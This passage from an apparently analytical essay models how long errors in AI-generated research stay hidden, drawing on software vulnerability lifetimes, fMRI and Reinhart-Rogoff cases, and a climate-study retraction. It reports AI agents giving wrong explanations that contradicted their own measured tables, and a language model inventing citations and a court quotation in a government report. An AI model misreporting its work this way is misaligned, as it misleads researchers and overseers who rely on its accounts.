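Errors sometimes go unnoticed because the wrong answer looks reasonable. A program that needs a boiling point will accept any plausible temperature, so it can miss errors like those Sebastian Pios found.

Users can also adjust their work around a fault without knowing it exists. Chang's group did this when it fitted 16 copies of its model. In a more ordinary case, a chemist might follow a published recipe, get a poor yield and raise the temperature until the reaction works. The chemist may never find out whether the published temperature was wrong or the laboratory's equipment was unusual, and so reports no error.

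The hardest errors to notice are wrong explanations of correct results. Even a successful replication may not reveal them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* points out that the original study and the replication may share a faulty measure or overlook the same outside influence, so the effect appears both times for a reason neither team understands.

AI agents make this kind of error too. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice, where passing muons and electrons produce flashes of light. The agents had to find out whether they could tell the two kinds of particle apart by the arrival times of the photons (particles of light). One good method is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one. At a distance of 10 metres, this share is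 about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, because a muon sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector, while light from an electron is more spread out in time.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the question without a hint about which measure to use. Three of them calculated a slightly different measure, the share of photons that arrive in the first 20 to 25% of each flash's total duration. At 10 metres this also separates the particles well, with a share of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst, when in fact muons do.

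Their measure worked for another reason. At 10 metres, an electron typically gives about eight times as many photons as a muon. With so many photons, a few are likely to arrive very late and stretch the total duration of the flash, so most of the others fall into its first quarter. At 25 metres, the two particles give similar, small numbers of photons, and the measure is 0.51 for both. Someone who used the method only at 10 metres would keep getting good results and have no reason to question the explanation.

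Across the whole study, Eulig found a correct result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini models. In one of the Claude runs, the instructions included a false statement about the physics. The agent checked the statement against its data and rejected it, but then defended its preferred measure with claims that its own tables contradicted. For example, it said muon light would spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although it had measured a spread of under 7.

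As a simple check, Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent did not use as evidence, and then testing that prediction. This caught four of the seven cases. The other three required calculating the better measure on the same data, which is possible only if someone already knows that measure. The checks may do less well elsewhere, since Eulig designed them after classifying the runs. They also can't prove an explanation right, because a wrong one may pass every test that anyone thinks of.

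The study covers one simulated experiment, and one person classified all the runs, so it shows that these errors occur but not how common they are in AI research. The most useful detail for estimating d is that the contradicting numbers were often already in the agent's output, so a reader could detect the error by comparing the explanation with the table, without running a new experiment.

### How visible different errors are

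No single value of d fits all of these cases, so the table groups errors by visibility and gives a rough d for each group. The values are judgements informed by the cases above, since nobody has measured them directly. They apply only to exposed errors. Using the photon method at 10 metres does not expose the error, because nothing that happens at that distance could reveal that the explanation is wrong.

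| Kind of error | Example | What can reveal it | Rough d |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops the work | A reaction that yields no product | Ordinary use | 0.8–0.95 |
| It conflicts with a direct test | An effect that does not exist | Replication | 0.5–0.8 |
| It gives a plausible wrong answer | An inaccurate boiling point, or Chang's structures | Comparison with a better, independent source | 0.1–0.4 |
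| It explains a correct result wrongly | The agents' account of the photon times | New conditions, or close reading | 0–0.2 |

If an effect does not exist, a replication will fail to find it in the claimed direction about 97% of the time. The value for direct tests is lower because researchers may then disagree about which study was at fault, or fail to get the replication published, as happened to Melanie Mitchell.

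For AI-generated findings, the less visible groups of errors probably matter most. An agent that writes and runs its own code will run into many of the errors that stop the work, and can fix them before release. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about training, the remaining errors will also tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Suppose that 5% of exposed errors stop the work, 35% conflict with a direct test, 35% give a plausible wrong answer and 25% are wrong explanations. The average d is then about 0.4, using the middle of each range in the table.

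A different mix would change this figure considerably, so a range of 0.2 to 0.6 is more defensible. Multiplying that range by an exposure of 0.05 to 0.3 gives an estimate that people would eventually recognise and report between 1 and 18 of every 100 wrong findings.

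## How long errors stay hidden

The third premise is that people find errors early enough to matter. Even if they eventually recognise as many as 18 of every 100 wrong findings, an overseer may have to wait a long time for those discoveries. In the model, whether the premise holds depends on F(t), the share of eventually discovered errors that people have found by time t.

Software is the best place to measure F(t). Programmers store every change to a project with its date, and a public US database lists known security flaws. Researchers can therefore estimate when an error entered the code and when someone removed it. A paper has a publication date, but no comparable register shows when somebody first noticed a mistake in it.

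### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve shows what share of a group of errors is still hidden at each age. It starts at 100% and falls as people find errors. If it is at 40% after five years, people have found 60% of the errors. For errors that someone eventually finds, the curve equals 1 − F(t).

The hazard rate is the share of still-hidden errors that people discover in a given period. Yearly discoveries can fall even when this rate is constant, because fewer errors are left to find. If people find 100 of 1,000 hidden errors in one year and 90 of the remaining 900 in the next, discoveries drop but the hazard rate stays at 10% per year.

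In the simplest case the hazard never changes. The lags then follow an exponential distribution:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/m)

Here m is the mean lag and the hazard is 1/m. With a mean lag of four years, the hazard is 0.25 per year. Each year people find 22% of the errors still hidden at the start of that year, slightly less than 25% because fewer errors remain hidden as the year goes on. Out of 1,000 errors, they find 221 in the first year and 172 in the second. The table shows F(t) for this mean and two others.

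| Time since release | Mean lag of 2 years | Mean lag of 4 years | Mean lag of 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| 1 year | 39% | 22% | 13% |
| 4 years | 86% | 63% | 44% |
| 10 years | 99% | 92% | 76% |

The earlier worked example assumed that people find 60% of discoverable errors within two years. If the mean lag before discovery were four years, the figure would be 39%.

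A constant hazard also means that an error hidden for ten years would take another four years to find, on average, just like a new one. The hazard is rarely quite constant, because most groups contain both easy and hard errors. Suppose half the errors in a group have a mean lag of one year and half have a mean lag of seven, so that the overall mean is still four. People then find 38% of the errors in the first year, instead of the 22% they would find with a constant hazard. But after four years, 97% of the errors still hidden are hard ones, and after ten years 12% of the whole group is still hidden instead of 8%. The hazard falls because people find the easy errors first, so an overseer who judged the whole group by its first year would expect the rest to surface much sooner than they do.

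### What the studies of software flaws measured

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, in eleven open-source projects. These included the Linux kernel, the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The paper defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it.

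The fix is fairly easy to find because programmers often label it with the flaw's official number. It is harder to find when the flaw was introduced. For each fix, the team looked up when someone had last changed the lines it removed and the lines around any code it added. These dates often differed, so the team averaged them, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines.

The team tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced by hand. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days, and the estimates were 117 days too long on average. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out when averaged, so the team reported averages only for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities.

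The mean lifetime of a vulnerability across all the projects was 1,501 days, or about four years. The mean was about two years in Chromium, seven in OpenSSL, 7.9 in PHP and 8.7 in Tcpdump. Firefox, Chromium and Linux supplied about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities, which lowers the overall mean. If each project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well. It predicted that 22% of the vulnerabilities would be gone after 376 days, and the actual share was 20%. Its prediction of 90% after 3,520 days matched the data. It fitted poorly for lifetimes beyond about 5,000 days, partly because much of the code isn't that old.

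*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) found shorter lifetimes in a much wider set of projects. It collected 3,663 vulnerabilities from 1,096 projects and measured survival for 3,645 of them. Half were gone within 511 days, but the mean was 948 days, or 2.6 years, and one lasted more than 20 years. If every flaw had the same constant chance of being fixed each day, a mean of 948 days would imply a median of about 657. The lower median suggests that programmers fixed many flaws quickly and left others for a very long time.

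The shorter lifetimes partly reflect a different starting point. About 61% of these vulnerabilities arose from more than one change to the code, and the first and last of those changes were about four years apart on average. Iannone and colleagues measured from the last change, when the flaw was complete. Alexopoulos and colleagues chose to measure from the first, although their averaging method often gives a date between the two. Either choice is reasonable, but an overseer comparing lags between systems would have to use the same one for all of them.

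Both studies cover only vulnerabilities that somebody had found and fixed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, draws on rarer data, more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private collection spanning 2002 to 2016. These exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, for which no public fix exists. The public still didn't know about more than half of these vulnerabilities.

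Ablon and Bogart could include the secret flaws by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each flaw for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose researchers follow ten flaws and one becomes public after a year, leaving 90% hidden. Three others, found recently, are still secret after two years of observation, so they count for those two years and then drop out. If one of the remaining six becomes public in year three, five-sixths of that group stay hidden, and the estimated share still hidden is 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%.

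The zero-day vulnerabilities in RAND's study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the private group discovered them. About a quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. These figures exclude the time the flaws were in the software before the group found them.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws still hidden | Mean |
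|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iannone and colleagues | Last change that contributed to the flaw | Fix | Left out | 2.6 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Estimated date when the flaw entered the code | Fix | Left out | 4.1 years |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery | Public knowledge | Included | 6.9 years |

The RAND figure may not apply to other collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. Craig Young, a researcher at the security company Tripwire, told Information Security Buzz that people often find the same flaw independently. He said a third to two-thirds of the flaws he reported to companies that pay for such reports were duplicates. Private groups may keep the flaws that others are least likely to find, while people seeking rewards probably look in the same places with similar tools.

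### Why the averages mislead

Averaging the lifetimes of only the errors found so far will usually give too short an estimate, because the errors that take longest to find are still hidden. Suppose programmers add errors to a project at a steady rate, and each error takes ten years to find on average. Ten years after the project starts, people will have found 37% of the errors, and the average lag for those will be only 2.8 years instead of ten.

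After another ten years, the average delay on record will be 4.8 years. The average rises because the longer record includes some of the slower discoveries, not because errors are harder to find or people are searching less.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year in real software projects rose by about 43 days per year. They concluded that programmers were probably adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them, because the distribution of ages stretched but stayed exponential. If programmers had been introducing fewer flaws, young flaws should have made up a shrinking share of the total, and the distribution should have changed shape. The code was also getting older, which leaves room for older flaws.

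People can keep finding old errors in code that has already been searched thoroughly. Around 2016, open-source projects began to make wide use of modern fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find ones that crash it. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of the memory flaws found in Linux to jump as fuzzers exposed a backlog, then to fall, but it did neither. In the part of Linux that handles USB devices, one researcher reported batches of vulnerabilities in 2017 and 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Two of the five longest-lived flaws in the hand-traced data were found in those USB searches.

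Ordinary maintenance doesn't reliably expose errors either. Iannone and colleagues describe a flaw in the CivetWeb web server that survived 1,692 changes to the file containing it. The eventual fix altered two comparisons. They also found only a weak relationship between a project's popularity and how long its vulnerabilities lasted, so having many users doesn't guarantee that a flaw will be short-lived.

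### Two old flaws and a new way of searching

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, many ten or twenty years old. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains two of the old flaws in detail.

A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, stayed hidden for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which parts have arrived. In 1998, OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver list separate ranges of data. The code checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. This was harmless on its own, but combined with a second mistake, it could crash the computer if the start of the range was both below one position and above a later one.

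That can happen because the positions are numbers that wrap round to zero after about four billion, like the hours on a clock. If the start was about two billion away from the real data, the program's arithmetic placed it on both sides at once. Ordinary traffic never contains such a number, so the code could run for decades without crashing, but an attacker could send one deliberately and crash the machine remotely.

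The other flaw was in FFmpeg, a software library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. An entry of 65,535 means the part belongs to no slice. Ordinary videos use only a few slices per frame, so the numbering never gets that high. But in a file with 65,536 slices in one frame, a real slice receives the reserved number. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent part of the picture as real and writes data where it shouldn't.

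The mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical because they thought an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

In the model, a use or test counts as exposure only if it can show the error. None of the five million runs had the necessary input, so none counted as exposure. Alexopoulos and colleagues had estimated the mean lifetime of FFmpeg vulnerabilities at about three years. This one was already in the code when they did their study, but it couldn't affect the average because nobody had found it.

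For years, the chance of discovering these flaws at any given time was close to zero, but it rose sharply within weeks. Claude read the code, looked for conditions that the programmers had overlooked, and ran the program to test its suspicions. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. When Anthropic tested its models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos Preview caused 595.

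Anthropic makes the model and chose which flaws to describe, so these two cases don't show how old a typical hidden flaw is. At first, outsiders could check few of the other claims, because programmers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the reported vulnerabilities by publication. But the two flaws are specific enough for anyone to examine, and they show how quickly an apparently stable hazard can change.

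A better method can raise the average lag even though it speeds up discovery. Suppose a developer releases 1,000 errors on one day, and the hazard of discovery is only 0.02 per year. After 27 years, people have found 417 of them, with an average lag of about 12 years. A new method then finds half of the remaining 583 within a month. The average lag of all discovered errors rises to about 18 years, so an overseer who watched only that average would think discovery had got worse.

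### Lags in published research

Time to retraction is the easiest lag to measure in research, because journals publish a dated notice when they withdraw a paper. In 2013, Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined 2,047 retracted articles listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The average time from publication to retraction was 33 months. It was 50 months for articles published in 2002 or earlier, and 24 months for later ones.

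Journals may have become quicker to retract, but the more recent articles had also had less time to show long lags. A paper published in 2010 could not show a ten-year lag in a 2013 study. Steen and his colleagues acknowledged that flaws in some recent articles might not have been discovered yet.

Retraction lags are a poor guide to honest mistakes for two further reasons. The same team attributed about two-thirds of these retractions to misconduct and only about a fifth to error. The lags also run until the journal acts, which can be long after someone recognises the problem. In Geoffrey Chang's case, the first retractions came only three months after the conflicting protein structure appeared. That structure appeared five years after the first of the group's five papers but only nine months after the last. The gaps differed because a single discovery exposed the faulty program behind all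 five. Errors with a common cause tend to surface together, so their lags depend more on when that cause is discovered than on how visible each error was.

A fault in brain-imaging software affected far more papers. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The software divides the brain into small cubes and looks for clusters of neighbouring cubes that appear active together. Random noise also produces clusters, so the software has to calculate how large a cluster must be to be unlikely to arise by chance.

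That calculation depends on how closely the noise in one cube resembles the noise in nearby cubes. The common programs assumed that this resemblance fades quickly with distance, along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than the programs allowed for. Researchers had used this kind of calculation since the 1990s, and it gave plausible pictures of brain activity. A researcher looking at one study had no obvious way to tell that a cluster was only noise.

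In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson reported the results of about three million group analyses of public scans from 499 healthy people. The people had been resting in the scanner, but the team analysed their scans as if they came from experiments. Since there was no real effect to find, a reliable method should have found one in only 5% of analyses. With some settings, the common programs found one in up to 70%. Stricter settings gave rates much closer to 5%. The team also found a separate programming error that had been in one package, AFNI, for 15 years. AFNI's developers fixed it in 2015.

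The paper that reported the error then needed correcting too. It said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the size of the whole literature. Nichols soon published an estimate that about 3,500 papers had used the most vulnerable settings, and the journal replaced the figure of 40,000 with "a number of" studies. The correction also limited the concern to weakly significant results. AFNI's developers later argued that the 70% figure came from the worst of thousands of test cases, and that the 15-year-old error had made little difference. But they accepted that the assumption about noise was generally wrong and changed their software.

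Here the lag depends on whether we measure it for the method or for the individual papers. Researchers recognised the fault in the method after about two decades. For most of the papers that relied on it, nobody has established whether the reported brain activity was real. Eklund and his colleagues noted that researchers had often failed to keep or share the data needed to check. The same could happen with a group of AI-generated findings that share one analysis program. Researchers could learn that the program was faulty without being able to tell which findings were wrong as a result.

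### Where software is a fair guide to research

The fMRI fault, like the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, went unnoticed through heavy use because the ordinary results looked fine, and it was found when someone applied a new kind of test. Public scans and cheap computing made Eklund's test possible, and AI systems that check papers may now raise the rate at which other research errors are discovered. Software flaws are an especially close comparison for AI research done entirely in code, where a bug alone can make a finding wrong.

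Vulnerabilities are unusual bugs, however, because they may cause no trouble until someone attacks them, whereas most users notice when a program loses their work. The measured lifetimes therefore probably overestimate how long an error stays hidden when it stops the work, as when a published chemical reaction yields no product. They are a better guide to errors that give plausible wrong answers.

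Errors of that kind probably take longer to find in research than in software. Companies pay people to find vulnerabilities, and attackers have their own reasons to look, whereas someone who finds an error in a paper usually gets little for it. A suspected software flaw is also easier to confirm. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs their team sent to the makers of Firefox, found by an earlier Claude model, were real. They could be that accurate because a standard tool detects when a program misuses memory. In research, by contrast, a failed replication can leave researchers arguing for years about which study was wrong.

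People may also run old code every day for decades, but researchers usually move on from an old paper. In the economics journals that Mueller-Langer and colleagues studied, older articles were less likely to have a published replication, even though there had been more time to replicate them. This suggests that the hazard of discovering an error in research falls with age, and that an error nobody catches in the first few years may stay hidden much longer than an exponential curve predicts.

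A mean lag of four years is thus a reasonable starting point for F(t), but probably optimistic for most empirical research. Combined with the earlier estimates of exposure and detection, it implies that between 0.2 and 4 of every 100 wrong findings would be shown to be wrong within a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the system that produced them. After ten years, the range would be about 1 to 17. If the mean lag were seven years, the range after one year would be 0.1 to 2.4.

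## What happens before an error is found

The fourth premise is that people can undo the damage an error has done by the time they find it. If errors take four years to surface on average, researchers have plenty of time to build on a wrong finding, and governments and companies have time to act on it. A journal can correct the finding with a short notice, but correcting everything that relied on it is a much bigger job that grows while the error stays hidden.

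### How dependent work grows

Research can be pictured as a network in which each finding is linked to the later findings that depend on it, but not to those that merely cite it. An error can spread along these links from one finding to the next.

In the simplest case, 20 new works a year rely on a wrong finding, and no other works rely on those. After four years there are 80 works to check, and each further year adds 20.

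The total grows much faster if the dependent works gain dependents too. Suppose every work in the network, including the original, gains r new dependents a year. The total number of works after t years is then

N(t) = exp(r × t)

The table compares the two kinds of growth. The second column counts only dependent works, while the last two also count the original.

| Lag | 20 a year, with no further dependents | Every work gains 0.5 a year | Every work gains 2 a year |
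|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 years | 40 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 4 years | 80 | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| 7 years | 140 | 33 | 1.2 million |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. No single finding will have a million works depending on it, because researchers move on to other topics and most papers lead to little follow-up work. The value of r is also lower than a citation count suggests. If papers gain two citations a year but only one citation in ten involves real dependence, r is 0.2, and the total after four years is only 2.2. AI systems could raise r, since they can read a new paper on the day it appears and write a follow-up within hours.

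When growth compounds, the average lag understates the damage, because most of the damage comes from the errors found last. Suppose half of a group of errors are found after one year and half after seven, for an average of four years. If each error gains 20 dependents a year, the average error has 80 dependents when it is found, the same as if every error had taken four years. But if every work gains 0.5 dependents a year, errors found early affect 1.6 works each and errors found late affect 33. The average is about 17, more than twice the 7.4 that a four-year lag would give.

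Growth may also continue after discovery, since von Hippel found that a failed replication made little difference to later citations.

### A spreadsheet error in the debate over public debt

In May 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which compared 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% in years when a country's public debt was above 90% of GDP, and about 3 to 4% when debt was lower.

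The paper appeared while governments were arguing over how quickly to cut the debts left by the financial crisis. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) describe how politicians used it. The budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, who ran the British finance ministry, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited it often. By April 2013, Google Scholar listed 538 works by other people that mentioned the paper.

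Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found the error after trying to replicate the paper for a course assignment. He could not get Reinhart and Rogoff's results from the data on their website, and his professors at first assumed he had made a mistake, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). The public files didn't show which years and methods the paper had used. Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, recalls that Herndon asked three times for the full documentation. Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and he and his professors posted their critique 11 days later, on 15 April. By then the error had been in print for almost three years.

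The spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which dropped five countries. For the high-debt group, the important one was Belgium, with 25 years of high debt and average growth of 2.6%. Besides this error, the critics objected to two choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given each country equal weight, however many years it had spent in high debt.

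Herndon and colleagues calculated average growth above 90% debt under each combination.

| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, with each year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| With the spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| With the missing years only | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| With the missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| With all three | 0.0% |
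| With all three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Each choice has little effect on its own, but the missing years and the country weights have a large effect together because of New Zealand. Without the missing years, the data for New Zealand included only one year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Equal weighting made that year count as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt.

In *Errata*, a note dated 5 May 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) corrected the spreadsheet error and thanked their critics for pointing it out. They rejected the other two charges, and Rogoff called the spreadsheet error minor. The table supports him on that narrow point, since the error moved the average only from 0.3% to 0.0% once the other two choices were in place. The critics' own figures still show slower growth above 90% debt (2.2%) than in the band just below it (3.2%). These figures don't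 show that debt causes slow growth, because a recession also raises a country's debt.

The correction fixed the paper but left a dispute about method, and it could not show which budget decisions had depended on the figure of −0.1%. Governments had other reasons to cut spending, and Pollin claims only that the paper supported the case for austerity. A minister who cited it might have made the same cuts without it. The damage could therefore have been very large or close to nothing, and checking the spreadsheet would not settle which.

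### A climate estimate in central banks' scenarios

The chain of dependence is easier to follow in a more recent case. On 17 April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* on how changes in temperature and rainfall affect incomes. They projected that further climate change would leave the world economy 19% smaller by mid-century than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year.

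Central banks began to rely on the *Nature* study within seven months. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test how climate change could affect them. Its fifth set of long-term scenarios, released in November 2024, used the study's damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into economic losses. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of global GDP in the previous set to 7–15%. Ortec Finance, which sells risk software to financial institutions, then added the new scenarios to its product, so its customers were also relying on the study indirectly.

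The economist Solomon Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found an error in the study's data. According to the Daily Herald, they removed one country at a time from the analysis. Most countries made little difference to the results, but removing Uzbekistan changed them dramatically. In the dataset, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces this drop to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted with the wrong kind of exchange rate, so they did not match the later figures, which came from a different source.

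Hsiang's team could run this test because it had the full dataset. But PIK notes that the data had also gone through peer review before publication, so access alone was not enough, and someone had to try removing Uzbekistan.

A second critic, Schötz (2025), came from inside the institute. He argued in *Matters Arising* that the study underestimated its uncertainty because it did not account for regional economies rising and falling together. If 20 regions of one country have a bad year for the same reason, treating them as 20 separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. According to Retraction Watch (2025), he concluded that the findings were not statistically significant after a proper correction.

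*Nature* published the two critiques in August 2025, about 16 months after the study, and the authors released a revised analysis the same month. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports that the projected loss fell from 19% to 17%, and from $38 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The authors corrected the Uzbek data and added new statistical controls at the same time, so the small change in the headline figure doesn't show that the Uzbek data had little effect. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored links between distant regions with connected economies. The authors replied that the correlations faded with distance.

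The journal decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. By then other papers had cited it 168 times. The authors plan to submit a new version.

The central banks' network reacted quickly. It posted a notice in August, and on its scenarios page it told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results" (NGFS, 2024). On the day of the retraction, it warned users to take the retraction into account (NGFS, 2025). But it did not plan to introduce a new method until its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. For about a year, banks therefore knew that the study behind the loss estimates had been withdrawn but had no replacement from the same source.

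### AI-written advice for the Australian government

A report can also reach a government without passing through a journal. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent works, including a book supposedly by one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

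Rudge found these errors using only the published report and his knowledge of the field, which made him doubt that his colleague had written such a book. A false inference from real sources would have been much harder to spot.

In October, the department published a corrected version that removed the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. That is reassuring if other evidence supported them, but if they depended on the false references, they stayed in place after losing some of their support. To tell which is true, a reader would have to know what evidence each recommendation needed.

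### How one claim can return as several

In all three cases, critics could trace the problem to a single document. AI research systems could make this harder by repeating a wrong claim until it appears to have independent support.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes how an AI-generated claim could appear to be confirmed without anyone running a new experiment. One AI system publishes a claim, and a second finds it in a literature search and cites it as evidence for its own conclusion. A third system then finds that the two papers agree and treats the second as confirmation of the first. Chauhan calls this replication laundering. In a related problem, called ghost evidence, several systems draw the same false conclusion from the same one-sided literature, and later systems count them as separate sources.

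Counting one piece of evidence several times can make a claim that is probably false look probably true. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a study is four times as likely to give a positive result if the claim is true as if it is false. One positive study raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Three independent positive studies would raise the odds to 64:9, or 88%. If two of the three only restate the first one's result, the probability should still be 31%.

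Something similar happened without AI when one faulty program made Geoffrey Chang's protein structures seem to support one another. Other researchers also have less reason to test a result that appears confirmed, so this kind of repetition could reduce testing and delay the discovery of an error.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this loop in AI systems, but not all of it. Chauhan cites a report that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. The report came from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text. AI-generated medical text has also contained invented citations. In another study, a ChatGPT model wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. A third study found that three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted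 articles on stem cells in their answers.

These results show that false references get into accepted papers and that AI systems use withdrawn research without warning. Chauhan goes too far in presenting the invented citations as small-scale ghost evidence, because a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is different from several systems appearing to confirm the same false hypothesis. Chauhan is more careful about replication laundering, which the paper describes as "supported structurally rather than directly". The conditions for it exist, but the paper has no documented case.

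The paper's estimate of how much AI systems amplify bias is also conjecture. It starts with the gap between the share of published claims that look successful and the share that are true. In psychology, about 92% of published claims look successful and about 36% replicated in one large project, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan then supposes that literature search, text generation and automated review each favour positive results, by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together would multiply the bias by 2.18.

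Nobody measured those factors in an AI research system. Chauhan chose them as rough, cautious translations of results from other studies and says they need testing. The formula also requires each factor to be at least 1, so it cannot describe a system that reduces bias, for example by searching for failed replications. Multiplying the gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The paper therefore treats the result as an index, but the index has no clear unit, so readers cannot tell from it how many false claims to expect.

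The same process could revive errors that people have already found. Chauhan imagines a system that looks for ways to improve self-control. Older psychology papers support the idea that willpower runs down with use, but a large replication in 2016 found little evidence for it. If its search returns only the older papers, the system could propose the discredited idea as a promising new direction without fabricating anything.

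### What a recall would require

When a finding turns out to be wrong, researchers need a record of which conclusions depend on it. A list of citations is a poor substitute. If 80 papers cite the finding and eight depend on it, someone has to read all 80 to find the eight, and may still miss a report or software that used the finding without citing it.

The central banks' network produced such a record for its own scenarios. A cover note from NGFS (2025) lists the outputs that used the retracted damage function. They include the GDP losses calculated directly from the function and all of one economic model's results that involve physical damage from climate change. NGFS also named outputs that users could keep, such as the short-term scenarios and most estimates of the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy. A bank that had used only those outputs didn't need to redo any work. But the list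 doesn't cover what banks and software companies did with the affected numbers.

AI research systems could keep better records than people usually do, because software can log each step as it happens. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built XCientist, a system that stores the passages behind each idea, the changes to the design, the code that ran and the experiments behind each conclusion. They then audited claims from XCientist and three other systems on three computing tasks. They checked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code that ran matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion.

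Each check resulted in a supported claim, a mismatch, or too little information to decide. The published counts for the three other systems add up to 344 checks. Only 14 showed a mismatch, but 172 (half) could not be decided. For XCientist, 3 of 362 checks showed a mismatch and 26 (7%) could not be decided.

The undecided checks matter most for a recall. If a piece of code turns out to be faulty and nobody can tell which claims came from it, every claim is suspect. The comparison probably favors XCientist, since the same team designed the system and the audit. It also covers only three tasks. The results still suggest that ordinary AI research systems leave out much of the information a recall would use.

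A record inside each project is only a start, because research usually depends on other groups' work. If each work has an 80% chance of recording the findings it depends on, the chance of tracing a chain of three works back to the original finding is 0.8³, or about 51%. For machine-made claims, the record would also have to show which papers contain new experiments and which only repeat earlier ones. Chauhan proposes that AI research papers disclose what literature the system could search, and gives an example in which the system cannot retrieve AI-generated reports until a person has checked them.

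Even a complete record would only identify the work that needs checking. Somebody would still have to rerun each analysis, which is possible only if the data and code are still available, and in the brain-imaging case they often weren't. Decisions based on those analyses are even harder to correct. A bank can recalculate a risk estimate, but it may already have refused loans because of the old one, and some harms cannot be reversed at all.

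## Whether silence is evidence of correctness

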